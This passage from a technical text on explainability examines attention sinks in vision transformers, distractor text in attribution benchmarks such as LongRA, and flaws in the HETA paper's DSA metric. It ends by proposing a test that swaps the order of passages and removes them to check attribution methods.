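An evaluator can't list a vision transformer's sinks in advance, because they are ordinary patches whose location changes from image to image. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* that about two or three patches per image develop exceptionally large vectors in the middle layers of the image models CLIP and DINOv2. In CLIP's ViT-L/14, which has 256 patches, these sinks begin to form around layer 9 and attract much of the attention from all tokens by layers 11 to 13.

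Lu and colleagues count a patch as a sink if the classification token gives the patch at least as much attention as the token gives itself. When they masked the strongest sink, another patch developed a large vector and took its place. Masking that one produced a third, and the sinks appeared in a roughly fixed order. To find all the potential sinks, they had to keep masking and rerunning the middle layers until no new sinks appeared.

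This substitution resembles what happened in Barbero and colleagues' model without a fixed start token. Because another patch can take over as the sink, an attention heatmap and a removal test can easily give conflicting results for a sink patch. The heatmap shows a bright spot on empty sky, but removing that patch alone would probably change little. The model may still need *some* patch to act as the sink.

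One remedy, which requires changing the model, is to add extra tokens called registers during training. They don't correspond to any part of the image and can serve as sinks instead of the background patches. Lu and colleagues cite Darcet and others, who found that registers reduce the number of patches with very large vectors, and later work showing that some artefacts remain.

Registers make attention heatmaps look cleaner partly because the heatmaps show only attention to image patches. Attention to registers is left out, like attention to an excluded start token, unless the author reports it separately. A heatmap from a model with registers also doesn't explain a model trained without them, because the two have different weights.

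Masking the sinks only in the last layers needs no training. Lu and colleagues report that it makes the features less noisy and modestly improves performance on several tasks. The better performance, unlike cleaner features alone, is evidence that the sinks are of little use in those layers.

### Distractor sentences in LongRA

Distractor text is easier to control than sinks, because researchers can insert it themselves. LongRA (Long-Range Agreement), which Vafa and colleagues introduced in 2021, places irrelevant sentences between two related words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". For example:

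"The team flew to Japan. The hotel had run out of coffee. In the morning they toured the capital, Tokyo."

When the model predicts "Tokyo", a good heatmap should presumably highlight "Japan" and "capital" rather than the words about the hotel's coffee. As with a grammar rule, this gives us a known answer to check the heatmap against, but the model may also use other words.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, published in April 2026, uses LongRA to test a new attribution method for text generators. HETA scores token i as

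scoreᵢ = Mᵢ · (½Sᵢ + ½Kᵢ)

M comes from attention rollout, weighted by the size of the value vectors. S measures curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes with token i's embedding. K measures how much the model's next-token distribution changes when a mask replaces the token. None of the three can be negative, so HETA can't show whether a token supported or opposed the prediction.

The paper's main scores for LongRA are Soft-NC and Soft-NS. They don't use the known answer, so they don't measure whether "Japan" ranks above the inserted sentence. An appendix adds AOPC, which is calculated by ordinary deletion. The table gives some of the results for the language model GPT-J, along with DSA, a score explained below, for a different dataset. Higher is better in every column.

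| Method | Soft-NC, LongRA | AOPC, LongRA | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.41 | 0.53 | −0.44 |
| ContextCite | 1.42 | 0.54 | −0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.87 | 0.52 | −0.34 |
| ReAgent | 1.68 | 0.57 | 3.60 |
| HETA | 10.3 | 0.60 | 4.80 |

ContextCite fits a sparse linear model to the effects of many random removals. HETA's Soft-NC is more than five times that of any of these methods, but its lead in AOPC is small. GiLOT, another method in the appendix, reached an AOPC of 0.59, 0.01 below HETA, and the paper reports a standard deviation of up to 0.04 between runs. HETA's large advantage therefore seems specific to the soft metric.

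HETA may have an advantage on the soft metrics because its K term measures the effect of masking, much as DeltaTrace gained from using the same replacement as its test. This can't be the whole explanation, because Soft-NC averaged only 2.23 over several datasets for the K term alone, compared with 9.78 for the full method.

### The mixed passages of the HETA paper

The paper also introduces 2,000 passages designed to have one relevant and one irrelevant part. Each begins with an excerpt from a story summary in the NarrativeQA dataset, followed by a science passage from the SciQ dataset and a question that the science passage answers. In the paper's example, the story is about a woman who returns to her village after a storm, the science passage explains that photosynthesis mainly occurs in a plant's leaves, and the question asks where photosynthesis takes place. The attributions are for the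 first token of the answer.

The score, Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA), is

DSA = (share of attribution on labelled words in the science passage) − (share on the whole story)

where the scores for the story and the science passage together sum to one. On Llama 3.1 70B, HETA scored 5.10 and ReAgent 3.78, while integrated gradients scored −0.28 and attention rollout −0.39.

A DSA of 5.10 is impossible for HETA under this definition. HETA's attribution scores are never negative, so the highest possible DSA is 1, when all the attribution is on the labelled words. A method with signed scores could exceed 1. For example, if the science passage's scores total 3 and the story's total −2, they sum to 1 and the DSA is 5. The appendix repeats the definition and doesn't explain the high values.

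The results table also shows an odd gap in scores. Across four models, five of the ten methods always scored between −0.52 and −0.09, and the other five always scored above 2. The software may have normalised the two groups differently, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell. The appendix also reports DSA averaged over LongRA and two other datasets that aren't built from a story and a science passage, but it doesn't explain which words count as evidence in those two.

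Even a correctly calculated DSA would be easy to misread. It counts every word of the story against a method but credits only a few words of the science passage. The example has 15 words in the story and 13 in the science passage. If the labels cover two words, say "photosynthesis" and "leaves", a uniform heatmap scores

2/28 − 15/28 = −0.46

Attention rollout's scores, between −0.52 and −0.39, are close to what a method that used no information about the model would get on this example. They are therefore not evidence that rollout gave the story especially high attribution.

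A more serious problem is that the story always comes first, so a method can improve its DSA by favouring late tokens. A method that scored each of the 28 words by its position alone, from 1 to 28, would get a DSA of −0.20, better than the uniform heatmap's −0.46. If the science passage came first, the same method would get −0.76. The appendix doesn't test the reverse order.

The fixed order may also lower the scores of methods that highlight sinks. If the software adds no start token, the first word of the story is likely to become the sink, and all the attention it receives counts as attribution to the distractor. This would lower attention rollout's score the most. In LongRA, the evidence comes first and the distractor is nearer to the prediction, so the order would have the opposite effect. Applying one clearly defined score to both datasets would be a useful way to check for these effects.

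The labels come from two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, although the caption of the results table calls them human annotations. The paper keeps only the tokens that both models marked. In an appendix, it reports that two human experts checked 200 passages and found that about 93% of the labelled tokens were correct and that the labels included about 88% of the tokens they should have. The labels are a good guide to where a reader would find the answer.

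The test scores are weaker evidence of what the model used. A large language model can probably answer many basic science questions without any passage. If so, a faithful heatmap might put most of its attribution on the question. DSA ignores the question's words and rescales the rest, so a method could score high even if it attributed very little to the passage. The paper doesn't report how often the models could answer without the science passage.

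Two other results in the appendix support HETA and don't contain impossible values. When the paper compared each method's top tokens with the labels, using an F1 score that can't exceed 1, HETA averaged 0.81 and ReAgent 0.63. The comparison used the same passages in the same order, so position may still have given HETA an advantage.

The other result comes from interventions rather than labels. The researchers replaced tokens' internal contributions to the prediction with those from a reference run and measured how much the answer's probability fell. On GPT-J, HETA's ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with these effects, compared with 0.49 for attention rollout. Surprisingly, a ranking based only on interventions reached just 0.62, so the two kinds of intervention must have differed. The result is still better evidence for HETA than its DSA scores.

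### When a distractor changes the computation

DSA assumes that attribution to the story is always an error. Kukreja and colleagues' study from November 2026 shows why this assumption can fail. They put different texts before a question and measured how much the logit of the correct answer changed. This is their example for "The capital of Germany is", where the answer is "Berlin":

| Text before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
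|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers lowered the logit almost as much as a false answer did, so a faithful signed heatmap would give that sentence a clearly negative total. Someone judging by eye or by DSA would rate the heatmap lower for this.

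Short irrelevant texts lowered the average logit on four of five language models, by between 0.38 and 1.45, but raised it by 0.52 on Qwen2.5-7B. Paragraphs of about 100 tokens lowered it on all five, by between 0.48 and 1.88. Moving the distractor after the question, or into the middle of it, made no clear difference to the drop, so position doesn't explain it. The study's default procedure for short distractors picks the most damaging one for each question. Randomly chosen distractors gave the same pattern but did less damage.

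The size of the effect also depends on which output is measured. On Llama 3.1 8B, short distractors lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.45, but its lead over the strongest competing answer fell by only 0.28 because the competitor's logit also dropped. A removal test based on the logit would therefore make the distractor look much more important than a test based on the lead would.

In these experiments, the model had to answer from what it learned in training or from the question itself. Distractors also reduced accuracy on HotpotQA and PubMedQA, even though the supporting text stayed in the prompt.

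To find the cause, Kukreja and colleagues looked for attention heads that attended to the distractor and, when it was present, contributed less to the correct answer. They split each head's output into a part from the distractor and a part from everything else. The distractor's part promoted words related to the distractor but had almost no direct effect on the correct answer's logit. That logit fell because the question's words contributed less to it.

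So the distractor lowered accuracy mostly by weakening the contributions of other tokens. Blocking attention to the distractor in about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average over four tasks. This supports the explanation, though the formula for blocked attention shows that blocking also strengthens the other tokens' contributions to those heads' outputs.

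Attribution methods will probably give such a distractor different scores. CP-LRP should score it near zero and give the question's words smaller scores than they would get without it. Removing the whole distractor sentence raises the logit, so leave-one-out would give it a negative score. AttnLRP's score might fall between the two, as it did for "The" in "The film shines". CP-LRP's heatmap would look the best of the three but would not show that the sentence about computers had made the answer less likely.

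### Swapping the order and removing the distractor

A better test would measure whether the distractor affects the model's output before judging the attribution it receives. For the photosynthesis example, this requires running the model on five inputs. The output is the correct answer's score minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer, and the numbers are made up.

| Text before the question | Output |
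|---|---|
| Story, then science passage | 6.0 |
| Science passage, then story | 5.9 |
| Science passage only | 7.0 |
| Story only | 2.5 |
| Neither | 3.0 |

The effect of the story is the output with both texts minus the output with only the science passage. This effect is −1.0 if the story comes first and −1.1 if it comes last. The effect of the science passage is 3.5 or 3.4. The last row shows whether the model needs the science passage. If the output in that row were also close to 7.0, the passage would not be a known answer for this question, even if someone had carefully labelled it as one.

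The experimenter then computes the attributions for both orders, without rescaling them, and sums the scores within each text. Suppose three methods give these totals. The DSA calculation uses absolute values and assumes that all the attribution to the science passage is on labelled words.

| | Story first: story, science | Story last: story, science | DSA, story first | DSA, story last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
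| Measured effect | −1.0, 3.5 | −1.1, 3.4 | – | – |
| Method A | −0.9, 3.3 | −1.0, 3.2 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Method B | 0.1, 3.5 | 2.6, 1.0 | 0.94 | −0.44 |
| Method C | 0.0, 3.6 | 0.0, 3.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the HETA paper's order, DSA ranks method C first and method A last, but only method A matches the measured effects in both orders. Method B gives higher scores to whichever text comes last. Swapping the order exposes this, as in the earlier test for position bias, because the method's scores change while the model's output hardly changes. Method C treats the two orders alike, but its scores don't reflect the story's harm.

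The opposite error is also possible. If a method gave the story a large score even though removing it made no difference in either order, the attribution would be hard to defend, unless the story contained helpful and harmful parts that cancel out. One can check for this by removing its sentences separately.

Removing a whole text has an advantage over masking words, because what remains is still normal language. Removal changes the positions of the remaining tokens, so the experimenter can repeat the test with neutral text of the same length in place of the story. It's best to use several neutral texts, since even the word "Calculator" changed the logit slightly in Kukreja and colleagues' example.

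Many attribution methods aren't designed to predict the effect of removing a whole passage, so their scores don't have to equal the measured effects. A fairer test checks, across many questions, whether stories with larger effects also receive larger scores. For methods with unsigned scores, such as HETA and attention rollout, this test has to use the absolute value of the effect, so it can't show whether they distinguish a harmful story from a helpful one.

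The start token should stay in place in all five inputs, with its score reported separately. Without the start token, the first word of whichever text comes first may become the sink, and swapping the texts would move the sink's attribution from one text to the other.
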